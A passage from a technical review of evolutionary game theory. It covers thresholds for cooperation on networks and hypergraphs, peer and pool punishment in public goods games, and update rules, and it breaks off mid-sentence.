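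The networks used to study hubs were grown by adding agents one at a time and linking each newcomer to two existing agents. The more strongly newcomers preferred well-connected agents, the larger the hubs became. A moderate preference lowered the threshold slightly, and a strong one raised it. This procedure also changes the number of triangles, so the effect is not due to hubs alone.

### When contributing pays by itself

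Wang and Su also examined all 12,111 connected networks of three to eight agents. Only the fully connected ones had no threshold for the public goods game. Between 98.6% and 99.1% had a threshold of 30 or less, depending on the update rule. In the donation game, cooperation could never succeed under pairwise comparison or the birth-death rule, and it failed on 52% of the networks even under the death-birth rule. Wang and Su conclude that group games have a fundamental advantage over pairwise ones.

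The comparison is uneven, however, because a donor never receives any of its own gift, so no benefit-to-cost ratio makes a donation worthwhile in itself. A contributor to a public good gets a share back, and it gains by contributing, whatever the others do, if r is above the harmonic mean of its group sizes. No group in the small networks has more than eight members, so every player gains by contributing when r is above 8. A threshold of up to 30 is therefore weak evidence that a network overcomes a social dilemma.

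A better test is whether selection favours contributing even when contributing lowers an agent's own payoff. The table applies this test to large networks, with payoffs averaged over groups.

| Network | Contributing pays most agents if r is above | Contributing pays hubs if r is above | Critical r, death-birth | Critical r, pairwise comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square lattice, four neighbours | 5 | no hubs | 3.57 | 5 |
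| Star | 4 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Ceiling fan | 4.5 | 3 | 3.38 | 5.25 |
| Two stars joined at their hubs | 4 | 2 | 1.82 | 2.67 |
| Many stars with all hubs linked | 4 | 2 | 1.33 | 2 |

The star does not overcome a dilemma here, although Wang and Su single it out as especially good for cooperation. On a small star, copying even hinders cooperation. With nine leaves, contributing raises the hub's own payoff if r is above 2.17 and each leaf's if r is above 3.33, but selection favours contributing only if r is above 4 under the death-birth rule and 4.64 under pairwise comparison. At r = 3.5, every agent would gain by contributing, but selection still favours defection. This is because a leaf's contribution to the hub's group helps its competitors as much as itself, and agents who copy one another respond only to differences in payoff.

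The joined stars pass the test under the death-birth rule. At r = 1.9, selection favours contributing even though it lowers the payoffs of both hubs and leaves. Under pairwise comparison, the threshold is 2.67, at which contributing raises the payoffs of the two hubs but not those of their leaves. The lattice also passes under the death-birth rule but not under pairwise comparison.

If agents add up their payoffs, the threshold for a large single star under pairwise comparison falls from 4 to 1.5, a level at which every agent gets back less from its own contribution than it puts in. Under the death-birth rule, the threshold stays at 4. Group games can therefore sustain cooperation in a real dilemma even under pairwise comparison, but this depends on how agents combine their payoffs.

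Wang and Su note that the dilemma may disappear when r exceeds the group size. They argue that the network is still essential because cooperation fails at any r in a fully connected population. Separate groups allow a contributor to end up ahead of the agents it competes with. This explains well why a threshold exists, but it does not show that the threshold is low enough to matter.

The same caution applies to their four real networks, which included alliances among 16 tribes in New Guinea and contacts among 17 barn swallows. The thresholds were 1.4 to 2.3 times the average number of neighbours. The tribes averaged 7.25 allies, which implies groups of about eight and a threshold of at least 13. At that threshold, most tribes would probably gain from contributing even if no other tribe did.

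### Strong and weak ties

All these thresholds assume ties of equal strength. Allen and colleagues found that cooperation does best when agents form strongly tied pairs. Suppose an agent chooses a neighbour, with stronger ties more likely to be chosen, and that neighbour then chooses one of its own neighbours in the same way. On large networks where no agent has too much influence, the death-birth threshold is 1 divided by the average chance that the neighbour chooses the first agent.

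If 100 agents all interact equally with one another, cooperation can never succeed. But if each spends half its time with one partner and divides the rest equally among the other 98, the threshold is about 4.2. Dividing a population into small groups has a similar effect. With very weak links between groups, the threshold is 4.26 for 20 groups of five, the same as on a square lattice of 100 agents, but 2,401 for two groups of 50.

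When networks of Grevy's zebras and Asiatic wild asses include every observed association, they are so dense that they behave like well-mixed populations. But both networks could support cooperation when Allen and colleagues gave much more weight to each animal's preferred companions.

Hubs are also less of an obstacle if their individual ties are weak. On a large wheel, where agents on a ring are also linked to a central hub, the threshold is about 7.7 if all links are equal. If every agent has the same total time for its contacts, the hub can spend only a little with each, and the threshold approaches 2. *Evolutionary games on isothermal graphs* applies this principle to a network of 30 agents that grew as newcomers linked preferentially to well-connected agents. Agents had 5.6 neighbours on average, but suitable link strengths reduced the effective number to 2.47.

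*Evolutionary dynamics of pairwise and group cooperation in heterogeneous social networks* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) studies a simple way to assign such strengths, in which a tie's strength is inversely proportional to the product of the two agents' numbers of neighbours. A tie between two hubs with 50 neighbours each is then 625 times weaker than a tie between two agents with two neighbours each. In the group game, a tie's strength determines how much an agent invests in a neighbour's group, what share it receives, and how likely it is to copy that neighbour.

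Weak ties between hubs substantially lowered the thresholds for both donation and public goods games, and with these ties, networks with unequal numbers of neighbours did better than regular ones. The study tested the pattern on 30,000 random networks and 13 real ones. It uses an approximation that ignores how neighbours' strategies influence each other over time, which yields simpler formulas than solving for every pair. The results cover only the death-birth rule, so they do not show whether these ties would also help under pairwise comparison.

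### How far exact methods reach

Under stronger selection, meeting times for pairs of agents are not enough, and one may have to track the strategies of all agents at once. With two strategies and 100 agents, there are 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) possible arrangements of strategies.

Rasmus Ibsen-Jensen, Krishnendu Chatterjee and Martin Nowak proved in 2015 that predicting the outcome is PSPACE-complete, which means it is among the hardest problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. Allen and colleagues explain that this rules out a general formula or a fast algorithm unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. The proof concerns the worst case, so predicting the outcome can still be easy on special networks such as stars.

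Even under weak selection, the number of equations grows with the square of the population. Using a 2011 laptop and an approximate solver that exploits the fact that most agents are not linked, Allen and colleagues needed 12 seconds for a network of 1,000 agents with four neighbours each and two minutes for 2,000. The Framingham network took 3.5 hours on a much more powerful machine, and a slightly smaller network of physicists who had written papers together took 23 hours. In October 2026, Wang and colleagues still gave about 5,000 agents as the largest population with a published exact threshold. By comparison, an ordinary laptop can simulate a lattice of 160,000 agents.

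### Networks that change

The calculation also assumes that links stay the same while strategies spread. If the links change, the walks back in time must follow the links that existed at each moment, and theorists must derive the condition for cooperation again. Qi Su, Alex McAvoy and Joshua Plotkin did this in *Strategy evolution on dynamic networks* (2023) for populations that switch between several networks. They found that switching can favour cooperation even if each network would prevent it on its own. The agents in this model do not control the changes.

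The update rule may hardly matter if agents can choose whom they interact with. In *Network topology and movement cost, not updating mechanism, determine the evolution of cooperation in mobile structured populations* (2023), Diogo Pires, Igor Erovenko and Mark Broom simulated agents who move around a network and play a group game with whomever they meet. The agents decide whether to stay or leave based on the group they are in. Cooperation evolved readily even when every place was linked to every other, the structure on which it always fails if agents cannot move. The outcome depended mainly on the network and the cost of moving, and different update rules seldom changed it. When links are fixed, cooperators have cooperating neighbours only because strategies spread locally, so it matters a great deal whether an agent competes with those neighbours or with agents two steps away. Moving agents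 can leave defectors behind, which brings cooperators together under any of the rules.

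## Punishment and other third strategies in group games

In the group games so far, agents could only contribute or defect. People in real groups can also punish defectors, reward contributors or stay out of the game. Punishment may deter defection, but it lowers the punisher's own payoff. Agents who contribute but don't punish benefit from the punishment without this loss, which theorists call second-order free-riding. If these agents replace the punishers, nothing deters defection.

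A model of this problem needs at least three strategies. Until 2024, the theory for networks covered either pairwise games with many strategies or group games with two. Wang and colleagues extended it to group games with many strategies, for large regular networks under weak selection, and used the result to work out when punishment succeeds.

### From line-ups to a replicator equation

Four co-players choosing among three strategies can form 15 different line-ups, if we count only how many co-players use each strategy. All four use the same strategy in three of these line-ups, split three-to-one in six, split two-to-two in three, and use all three strategies in the remaining three. To find an agent's average payoff, we need the payoff and probability of each line-up.

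The probabilities come from pair approximation. A neighbour of an agent with strategy j uses strategy i with probability

q(i|j) = xᵢ(k − 2)/(k − 1), plus 1/(k − 1) if i and j are the same.

If each individual has k = 4 neighbours and each strategy makes up a third of the population, each neighbour of a defector also defects with probability 5/9. The probability that all four defect is about 9.5%, compared with 1.2% in a well-mixed population.

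In the group an agent hosts, its co-players are its own neighbours. In each of the k groups hosted by a neighbour, they are that neighbour and the neighbour's other k − 1 neighbours, whose strategies tend to match the neighbour's. The average total payoff of strategy i is therefore

payoff in its own group + k Σₗ q(l|i) × (payoff in a group hosted by a neighbour with strategy l).

Under pairwise comparison with selection strength β, the replicator equation is

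dxᵢ/dt = (β/2) xᵢ(πᵢ⁽⁰⁾ − πᵢ⁽¹⁾),

where πᵢ⁽⁰⁾ is the average payoff of agents with strategy i and πᵢ⁽¹⁾ is the average payoff of their neighbours. A strategy spreads if its users earn more than the agents next to them. Under the death-birth rule, the comparison is with agents two steps away, as in games with two strategies.

For n strategies, pairwise comparison requires at most n(2n − 1) different average payoffs, so the work grows as n², compared with n³ under the death-birth rule. These growth rates treat each average as a single calculation, but with ten strategies and ten neighbours per agent, pairwise comparison needs up to 190 averages, each over as many as 48,620 line-ups. The calculation is much shorter if payoffs are linear in the numbers of co-players with each strategy.

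### The baseline without punishment

Under pairwise comparison, the ordinary public goods game has the same threshold, r = k + 1, on a large regular network as in a well-mixed population. A contributor receives more help from other contributors than a neighbouring defector does, but it gives that defector an equal amount of help, so their payoffs differ only by the contributor's net loss on its own contributions. With r = 3, c = 1 and k = 4, the contributor gets back 0.6 of the 1 it contributes in each of its five groups, so it earns 2 less than the defector, as it would in five well-mixed games. The network only slows the decline of cooperation to two-thirds of its well-mixed speed, because agents more often compare themselves with a neighbour who has the same strategy.

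Wang and colleagues point out that this makes pairwise comparison useful for studying a third strategy. Any other difference between the network and a well-mixed population must come from the third strategy.

### Peer punishment

Peer punishers contribute to the pool and also punish each defector in their group individually. A punisher pays α for each defector in the group, and each defector pays a fine f for each punisher. No one receives the fines. The example keeps r = 3, c = 1 and k = 4, and sets α = 0.7.

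Suppose a few punishers live among defectors. Each agent has 20 meetings with co-players, four in each of five groups. Because of past copying, a punisher has on average one punishing neighbour, whom it meets in two groups, and one other punisher two steps away, whom it meets in one. Its other 17 meetings are with defectors and cost it 17 × 0.7 = 11.9. A defector beside it meets punishers three times: the punisher itself in two groups, and the punisher's punishing neighbour in one. It therefore pays 3f. Since contributing also puts the punisher behind by 2, it earns more than the defector only if

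3f > 2 + 11.9, or f > 4.63.

For other values, the threshold is

f* = (k + 1)/3 × [c − rc/(k + 1) + kα] − α.

Wang and colleagues find that above this fine, defectors die out from any starting mixture of the three strategies. No fine can achieve this in a large well-mixed population, because a rare punisher loses payoff by punishing the defectors in its groups, while almost all the defectors it competes with are in other groups and are not fined.

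The network helps punishers less when defectors are rare. In a population of punishers, a defector meets punishers 17 times and loses 17f. A punisher next to it still meets defectors three times and loses 2.1. Punishers can resist defectors only if 17f > 2 + 2.1, or f > 0.24. In a well-mixed population, the average punisher almost never meets a defector, so a fine of 0.1 is enough.

If y is the share of punishers in a population that otherwise only defects, the network changes a punisher's lead over a defector by

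3(α + f)(1 − 2y)

compared with five well-mixed games. This is positive if punishers are in the minority and negative if they are in the majority. At f = 0.9, punishers and defectors earn the same in both populations when each makes up half. Below that fine, punishers need a majority to take over, and the network raises the share they need. Above it, they can take over from a minority, and the network lowers the share they need.

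A fine of 4.63 is harsh, because a defector loses that amount to every punisher in every group but saves only one unit by not contributing. The threshold is this high mainly because of the cost of punishing. If punishing a defector cost 0.1 instead of 0.7, a fine of 1.23 would be enough.

The threshold also depends on the update rule. By the same kind of count, rare punishers spread under the death-birth rule only if the fine is above about 7.3. This is surprising because the death-birth rule makes ordinary contributions easier to sustain. But under this rule a punisher's competitors are two steps away and share only one group with it, so it fines them less often.

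Above the threshold, punishers spread despite second-order free-riding. Plain cooperators earn more than punishers in the same surroundings, but at r = 3 only punishers can spread among defectors. Once the defectors are gone, punishers have no one to punish, so the two remaining strategies earn the same and their shares change only by chance. At a fine of 5, punishers need to make up only about 2.4% of this mixture to stop new defectors from spreading.

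### Pool punishment

Pool punishers pay for punishment in advance, much as taxpayers fund a police force. A punisher pays α in every group, even if nobody defects. A defector pays a fine f if its group contains at least one punisher, and additional punishers do not increase the fine. Payoffs are therefore nonlinear in the number of punishers, so the full equation is necessary.

The threshold for rare punishers is still easy to find. With α = 0.7, a punisher pays 5 × 0.7 = 3.5 in its five groups. A neighbouring defector pays the fine in the two groups they share and in no others. Contributing again puts the punisher behind by 2, so it earns more than the defector if

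2f > 2 + 3.5, or f > 2.75.

This is lower than the threshold for peer punishment because a rare pool punisher does not give up payoff separately to punish each of the many defectors around it.

The table gives the share of punishers needed to take over a population that otherwise contains only defectors.

| Fine | Peer, well-mixed | Peer, network | Pool, well-mixed | Pool, network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
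| 0.2 | 89% | impossible | impossible | impossible |
| 0.7 | 57% | 60% | impossible | impossible |
| 0.9 | 50% | 50% | impossible | impossible |
| 1.2 | 42% | 39% | 46% | 58% |
| 2 | 30% | 21% | 18% | 10% |
| 3 | 22% | 9% | 11% | any |
| 5 | 14% | any | 6% | any |

Pool punishers cannot keep this success if plain cooperators are also present. Once the defectors are gone, punishers still pay 3.5 for punishment while plain cooperators pay nothing for it, so the cooperators replace them. Defectors then replace the cooperators, because r is below 5. If the fine is below 2.75, everyone keeps defecting. Above 2.75, punishers can spread among the defectors again, and the population cycles from defectors to punishers to plain cooperators and back.

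Wang and colleagues say that both kinds of punishment resolve the social dilemma on networks. This somewhat overstates the effect of pool punishment, which prevents permanent defection but lets defectors return in every cycle.

The cycle may also be hard to sustain in a finite population. Its stability near the single-strategy states depends on how fast the next strategy grows and the previous one shrinks at each stage. At a fine of 5, the payoff differences are:

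| Nearly everyone is a | Lead of the strategy that grows | Deficit of the strategy that shrinks |
|---|---|---|
| Defector | punishers, 4.5 | plain cooperators, 2 |
| Punisher | plain cooperators, 3.5 | defectors, 19.3 |
| Plain cooperator | defectors, 2 | punishers, 3.5 |

The product of the deficits (about 135) exceeds the product of the leads (31.5), so once the swings are large, each strategy's lowest share shrinks from one cycle to the next. An infinite population never loses a strategy, but a finite one eventually would. The punishers could win permanently if the plain cooperators disappeared first, but the defectors would if the punishers disappeared first.

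### What happens when selection is stronger

Physicists had simulated punishment on square lattices well before this theory existed. Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010), in *Punish, but not too hard*, studied peer punishment at r = 3.8 and showed how punishers can escape second-order free-riders. Defectors spread quickly at first and leave only small islands of plain cooperators and punishers. Punishers have nobody to punish inside an island, so they earn the same as plain cooperators, and chance soon leaves most islands with only one of the two strategies. Each island then competes with the defectors separately. If the fine is high enough, islands of punishers do better and eventually take over the territory that plain cooperators could not hold.

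*Competition of individual and institutional punishments in spatial public goods games* (Szolnoki, Szabó and Czakó, 2011) maps the outcomes of peer punishment for different costs and fines. *Phase diagrams for the spatial public goods game with pool-punishment* (Szolnoki, Szabó and Perc, 2011) does the same for pool punishment. Both papers use pairwise comparison at a selection strength of 2 and sum payoffs over five groups. The table shows some of their results alongside the weak-selection thresholds.

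| Punishment | r | Cost | Outcome | Fine needed in theory | Fine in simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peer | 2 | 0.8 | defectors die out | above 5.53 | above 2.10 |
| Pool | 3.5 | 0.4 | all three strategies cycle | above 1.75 | above 1.30 |
| Pool | 2 | 0.1 | all three strategies cycle | above 1.75 | 0.79 is enough |

The theory predicts the main outcomes correctly. Under both kinds of punishment, only defectors survive if the fine is too low relative to the cost. If the fine is high enough, peer punishment eliminates defectors and pool punishment leads to a cycle. Both approaches also give an intermediate region where the result depends on the starting mixture or on chance. But the theory overestimates the necessary fine in all three cases, and in two of them the estimate is more than twice too high.

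The weak-selection theory also fails to predict several outcomes. At r = 3.5, defectors and peer punishers can coexist in the simulations if punishing costs less than about 0.19. This is impossible in the theory, where punishers do better the more common they are, so one of the two strategies always wins.

At r = 2 and a cost of 0.8, defectors, plain cooperators and peer punishers coexist for fines between 1.48 and 2.10. Punishers and defectors both lose a lot where their territories meet, so agents there can gain by switching to plain cooperation. A thin layer of cooperators forms along the border and sometimes spreads into the punishers' territory. Defectors break through where cooperators gather. For fines between about 1.00 and 1.48, the layer usually covers the whole border, and defectors eliminate first the punishers and then the cooperators. Punishers would win in this range if there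 were no plain cooperators, so second-order free-riding remains a problem on a lattice.

Raising the fine can backfire under pool punishment. At r = 2 and a cost of 0.01, raising the fine first allows punishers to survive among defectors and then to take over completely. If the fine rises further, defectors and plain cooperators return and all three strategies cycle. This happens because the higher fine weakens defectors, which allows plain cooperators to survive and displace the punishers. In the weak-selection theory, punishers can never take over permanently while plain cooperators are present.

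Helbing and colleagues report that without punishment, cooperators on the lattice survive if r is above 3.74 and eliminate defectors if r is above 5.49, whereas weak-selection theory has a single threshold at 5. Strong selection on a network therefore affects the game even with only two strategies, which makes the effects of punishment harder to isolate.

Simulations can also give the wrong result when the lattice is too small. In one case of pool punishment, only punishers survived after a random start on a lattice 390 agents wide. When the researchers began with separate blocks of each strategy, all three persisted in a cycle, which then invaded the punishers' territory. A random start gave the correct result only on lattices more than 1,500 agents wide. The weak-selection equation avoids this problem and covers every combination of cost and fine at once.

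The analysis of punishment assumes a network without triangles. Wang and colleagues note that triangles have no apparent effect on public goods games under pairwise comparison, but the evidence comes from two-strategy games in which a contribution helps everyone in the group equally. A fine depends on the strategies of both the punisher and the punished, and triangles increase the number of groups that two neighbours share, so triangles might change the punishment thresholds.

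### When defectors punish, or two kinds of punisher compete

Helbing and colleagues also simulated agents who defect themselves but punish other defectors. Such agents cannot survive alone, because they need contributors to exploit. But in the right proportion, they and cooperators who don't punish can together push back ordinary defectors. The punishing defectors keep other defectors away from the cooperators, whose contributions offset what the punishers lose by punishing.

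This alliance works only if punishing takes very little from the punisher's payoff, and it breaks down if the fine is too high. Defectors who punish also fine one another, so a higher fine makes them rarer. In one set of simulations, they disappeared when the fine reached 3.88, measured as the total a defector loses if all four co-players punish it. The population then behaved as if punishment did not exist. When the punishers were contributors instead, a higher fine never reduced cooperation.

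Peer and pool punishers can also compete. Szolnoki and colleagues found that peer punishers usually prevail, because punishing lowers their payoff only when defectors are nearby. Pool punishers survive only if peer punishment is weak. In some of these cases, defectors replace peer punishers, peer punishers replace pool punishers, and pool punishers replace defectors. In others, the two kinds of punisher undermine each other and everyone ends up defecting, so adding a second way to punish can reduce cooperation.

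### Rewards, opting out and recent models

*Co-evolution of social reward and punishment under institutional interventions* (2026) models peer punishment and reward in a well-mixed prisoner's dilemma. Punishers pay a cost when they meet a defector and rewarders pay one when they meet a cooperator, so as cooperation spreads, punishers pay less and rewarders pay more. Plain cooperators receive rewards without giving any, and are again second-order free-riders. Wang, Perc and Szolnoki also applied their equation to rewards, and to a public goods game with several stages and four strategies.

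Agents who opt out, usually called loners, receive a small fixed income instead of a share of the pool. *How Withheld Punishment Sustains Anti-Democratic Behavior in an Evolutionary Game* (2025) summarises the well-mixed case. Defectors replace cooperators, loners replace defectors once nobody is left to exploit, and cooperators replace loners. Depending on the payoffs, the population either ends up with only loners or keeps cycling, with swings whose size depends on the starting mixture. Cycles also occur in lattice simulations. The option to leave does not necessarily make punishment more common. *Non-participant externalities reshape the evolution of altruistic punishment* (2025) found only a limited effect in 10,000 calculations with different payoffs.

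Much of the recent work on punishment still uses well-mixed populations. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Punishment in bipartite societies*, divide a population into two subsets, such as managers and employees, and let cooperators punish only defectors from the other subset. Cooperation can be stable if both subsets punish equally. If one subset punishes less, defectors in the other face less punishment, and cooperation can collapse in the whole population. *Integrated strong reciprocity enables productive punishment and protective defection* (2026) finds that punishment, despite its cost, can raise the average payoff in a helping game with reputations.

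*Probabilistic punishment proportional to the payoff difference* (Ohdaira, 2026) studies cooperators, defectors and loners on regular, random and scale-free versions of a ring network. All three types can punish, and they are more likely to do so when their payoff differs more from their opponent's. Ohdaira presents this rule as a solution to antisocial punishment, in which agents punish those who contribute.

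Few researchers have used the general theory so far. In their October 2026 review, Wang and colleagues name two applications of it and 14 of the earlier theory for group games with two strategies. The 2024 study left some classic cases for later work, including loners and tax-funded rewards and punishments.

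## Overlapping groups and rules that sample several of them

In the group games described so far, each agent on a network hosts a game for itself and its neighbours. An agent with many neighbours therefore belongs to many groups and also hosts a large one, so researchers cannot vary the number of groups and their size independently, although the two are separate in real life. Members of the same group often have no link, so they play together but cannot copy each other. The network also does not specify whether three linked agents work together as a trio or only meet in pairs.

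For these reasons, *Evolutionary dynamics of higher-order interactions in social networks* (Alvarez-Rodriguez, Battiston and colleagues, 2021) puts the public goods game on hypergraphs. A hypergraph records each group directly as a hyperedge, a link that can join any number of agents. Let k now be the number of groups an agent belongs to, and m the number of members in each group. An agent can copy anyone it plays with and can also choose which of its groups to learn from.

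### Earnings in other groups

An earlier study, *Inter-groups information exchange drives Cooperation in the Public Goods Game* (Gracia-Lázaro, Gómez-Gardeñes and colleagues, 2014), had shown that agents need to know how their partners do in other groups. It simulated 1,000 agents who belonged to 1,000 overlapping groups. An agent picked one of its groups at random, then a random member of that group, and revised its strategy by pairwise comparison. The comparison counted the two agents' earnings in the shared group fully and weighted their earnings in other groups by a factor α between 0 and 1.

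At α = 0, cooperation never took hold, however large the synergy factor r was. All members of a group receive the same share, so a defector always earns more there than a contributor. A contributor can earn more than a defector only through its other groups, and only if those earnings count.

Dividing r by the group size m makes groups of different sizes comparable. Contributing increases an agent's own payoff if r/m is above 1. Cooperation appeared at an r/m of about 0.9 when α was 1, groups had ten members, and agents differed widely in how many groups they belonged to. The threshold was about 0.7 if each cooperator divided a fixed total among its groups.

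A small α was enough to make cooperation possible. Pair approximation explains why. If every agent belongs to k groups of equal size, selection favours contributing under weak selection when

r/m > (k − 1 + 1/α)/k.

With ten groups per agent, the threshold is 1 at α = 1, 1.1 at α = 0.5, 1.9 at α = 0.1 and 10.9 at α = 0.01. A small amount of information about other groups therefore provides most of the benefit.

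### Many groups, hubs and mixed sizes

In the model by Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues, each agent also picked one group at random, but then compared its payoff with that of the group's highest-scoring member. It adopted that member's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference between their payoffs. Each simulation had 1,000 agents in groups of two, three, four or five.

When there were just enough groups to connect the whole population, cooperation appeared at values of r/m below 1, and the threshold was lower for larger groups. As the number of groups rose, the threshold approached 1, the value for a well-mixed population. Overlap therefore did little to help cooperators unless there were few groups.

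Hubs, which here are agents who belong to very many groups, pushed the threshold back towards 1, the opposite of their effect in the simulations of scale-free networks. Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues explain that cooperators can survive in partly isolated regions of a sparse hypergraph, but hubs connect these regions to the rest. How payoffs are counted probably matters too. Agents in this model averaged their payoffs over all their games, whereas Gracia-Lázaro and colleagues added payoffs up and found that hubs helped cooperation.

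In *Evolution of Cooperation in the Presence of Higher-Order Interactions*, Burgio, Matamalas and colleagues (2020) reached a more favourable conclusion about unequal populations. Based on an analysis of when a strategy can invade, they expect reciprocity among players to grow with group size in these populations.

Hypergraphs can also mix groups of different sizes. Suppose the synergy factor of a group of size g is αg^β, where α is now just a constant. In a well-mixed population, contributing spreads if α exceeds

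1 / Σ p(g) g^(β−1),

where p(g) is the share of an agent's groups that have size g. If half the groups are pairs, half have five members and β = 2, the critical α is 1/3.5, or about 0.29. At this value, r is 1.14 in the pairs and 7.14 in the groups of five. Contributors lose by contributing in pairs, but their gains in the larger groups make up for it.

The effect of mixing group sizes depends on the game. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Group Cooperation on Heterogeneous Higher-Order Networks* (2025) reports that variation in group size lowers the threshold in multi-player snowdrift games but hardly changes it in public goods games. *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games* (2026) finds that when payoffs are nonlinear, two group sizes together can produce a wider range of outcomes than either size alone.

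Alvarez-Rodriguez and colleagues also tried to infer synergy factors from the author lists of 13 physics journals. The inferred r/m was highest for teams of three in *Physical Review Letters*, teams of five in *Physical Review Applied*, and single authors in a journal from the early 1900s. But they assumed that r/m is proportional to how common each team size is, so the results mostly show which team sizes are common. The results are weak evidence about the synergy factor unless scientists really do choose team sizes in proportion to r/m.

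### A sudden jump in cooperation

In *Explosive cooperation in social dilemmas on higher-order networks*, Civilini, Sadekar and colleagues (2023) mixed two-player prisoner's dilemmas with three-player versions. In both, everyone earns 1 if all cooperate and 0 if all defect. A lone defector earns 1.5 and a lone cooperator loses 0.5. The three-player game has two more payoffs, for cooperating and for defecting when one co-player cooperates and the other defects. In the main example, cooperating in that position earns 2.5 more than defecting.

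Let x be the fraction of cooperators and δ the fraction of games with three players. In a well-mixed population, cooperators then lead defectors by

6δx(1 − x) − 0.5.

The first term is largest when half the population cooperates, and the lead is then 1.5δ − 0.5. Cooperators can therefore never get ahead if fewer than a third of the games have three players. Just above a third, a state with about 50% cooperators suddenly becomes possible.

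| Share of three-player games | Cooperators needed at the start | Cooperators in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1/3 | no number is enough | 0% |
| 1/2 | 21% | 79% |
| All | 9% | 91% |

Civilini and colleagues simulated 1,000 agents on random hypergraphs, with pairwise comparison as the update rule and an average of 20 games per agent. The results closely matched the well-mixed equation, so the arrangement of the groups had little effect and the jump came from the payoffs. Threshold public goods games have the same pattern.

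The payoffs in the main example are also unusual. Everyone earns 1 under full cooperation and 0 under full defection, so a lead of 2.5 is possible only if some players do worse when a co-player switches to cooperation, which the usual definition of a social dilemma excludes. Without such losses, the lead can be at most 1, and cooperation can survive only if more than two-thirds of the games have three players. When the lead is exactly 1, the three-player game is a threshold game in which two of the three must cooperate.

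### Does a jump show that groups are irreducible?

Physicists often take such jumps as a sign that group interactions produce behaviour that pairwise interactions cannot. Francisco Pérez-Reche disputes this in a 2026 review, *Higher-Order Interactions in Complex Systems*. He argues that systems governed by different rules can behave in the same way, so the behaviour alone does not identify the rule. For example, oscillators can jump into synchrony even if they interact only in pairs.

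By this standard, the transition that Civilini and colleagues found is not evidence that the groups are irreducible. Pérez-Reche points out that sudden onsets with two stable outcomes are common in nonlinear systems where cooperation reinforces itself.

The review makes a different objection to *Evolutionary games on simplicial complexes* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2021). A simplicial complex is a hypergraph in which every subset of a group also counts as a group. Guo and colleagues found that populations moved from mostly defecting to mostly cooperating as group games became more common, and that strategies could coexist. They stated that pairwise games on any network of contacts could not reproduce this coexistence, but they compared their model with only one pairwise baseline. Spatial structure can produce coexistence in pairwise games, as it did in Nowak and May's simulations.

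Pérez-Reche proposes that a claim of irreducibility should specify which simpler models it rules out, what those models would have to reproduce, and how accurately. Whether the model of Civilini and colleagues counts as irreducible depends on these choices. Its three-player payoffs are not a sum of pairwise payoffs, so the game is irreducible by construction. In a linear version, a cooperator with one cooperating co-player would earn 0.5 less than a defector instead of 2.5 more, and the jump would disappear. Two-strategy pairwise games with fixed payoffs also cannot produce the table above in a well-mixed population, because they allow at most one mixed equilibrium and this model has two. But pairwise games with more strategies, or pairwise games in a structured population, might still produce a jump and a critical mass, so observing these in a real population would not show that its members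 play irreducible group games.

### Thresholds on hypergraphs

Weak-selection theory allows a more direct comparison, because one can calculate the threshold for cooperation on the same population with and without group games. In 2024 Anzhi Sheng, Qi Su, Long Wang and Joshua Plotkin extended the exact method based on coalescence times to hypergraphs of any shape. They examined all 93 networks of six agents that contain at least one triangle. Letting agents in triangles play three-player games lowered the threshold in only six of the 93. But when two such networks were joined by a link, group games consistently lowered the threshold. Joining two stars had a similar effect in pairwise games.

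The exact method is practical only for small populations. *A unified framework for imitation dynamics on higher-order networks* (Lin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of equations grows as the population size raised to the power of the largest group size plus one. For 100 agents in groups of up to four, that means on the order of ten billion equations.

In *Hyperedge approximation for stochastic processes on higher-order networks*, Sheng, McAvoy and colleagues (2026) found simpler formulas for large populations in which every agent belongs to k groups of equal size. Their method extends pair approximation by tracking how often each mixture of strategies occurs in a group. A cooperator again has, on average, one more cooperating co-player than a defector, now counted across its other k − 1 groups.

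In Sheng and colleagues' group donation game, a cooperator loses c in each group and gives b to every other member. Under the death-birth rule, selection favours cooperation if b/c > k, where k is the number of groups each agent belongs to, not its number of neighbours. If each agent belongs to three groups of four, b must therefore exceed 3c, so a cooperator gives more than 9c in total to its three co-players in each group. This game reduces to pairwise games, so Sheng and colleagues present the result only as a check on the method.

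The method also covers the irreducible public goods games in which each contribution is worth ω times the one before. For groups of three, the table shows how large the value of the first contribution must be, relative to its cost, before a lone contributor is more likely to take over than under neutral drift.

| Value of each further contribution | Three groups per agent | Very many groups per agent |
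|---|---|---|
| Half the one before (ω = 0.5) | 3.44 | 4.24 |
| The same (ω = 1) | 2.25 | 3 |
| Twice the one before (ω = 2) | 1.12 | 1.64 |

Belonging to few groups helps contributors in all three cases. The last column is the well-mixed limit.

### Learning from a successful group

These results all use one update rule. *Emergence of cooperation promoted by higher-order strategy updates* (Wang, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compares five rules for the public goods game on hypergraphs. To decide whom to copy, an agent chooses a group and a member of that group. Payoffs can influence either choice or both.

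Under two of the five rules, the agent picks the group at random, and both rules hinder cooperation. Under the other three, payoffs influence which group the new strategy comes from. One of these three has a particularly low threshold for cooperation. Under that rule, the agent picks a group that is doing well and then copies one of its members at random.

An example shows why it helps to ignore payoffs in the second step. Suppose an agent belongs to two groups of four, with r = 3 and c = 1. The first group has three contributors, who each earn 1.25 there, and a defector, who earns 2.25. The second has one contributor, who loses 0.25, and three defectors, who each earn 0.75. Defectors earn more than contributors within each group, but the first group earns 6 in total and the second only 2. An agent that compares the groups tends to choose the first, where most members contribute. If it then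 looked for the most successful member of that group, it would be more likely to copy the defector.

Wang, Yi and colleagues also found that overlaps between groups can promote cooperation. The random-walk method for linear games gives the size of this effect in a simple case. Suppose every agent belongs to five groups of five and can copy any co-player under the death-birth rule, with co-players it meets in two groups given double weight. The critical synergy factor is 4.17 if no two agents share more than one group, but 3.68 if the groups are the neighbourhoods on a square lattice, where many pairs share two. Triangles lowered the threshold on lattices for the same reason.

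### How many groups to consult

Lin and colleagues describe a family of update rules with two parameters, s and q. An agent picks s of its groups at random and then q random members of each. It copies one of these sq peers with a probability proportional to the peer's fitness, which depends on the peer's average payoff across all its groups. The rule is the death-birth rule when the agent samples all its groups and all their other members.

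On a large hypergraph where all agents belong to k groups of m members, s and q affect cooperation only through what Lin and colleagues call information diversity. This is the probability D that two of the consulted peers come from different groups:

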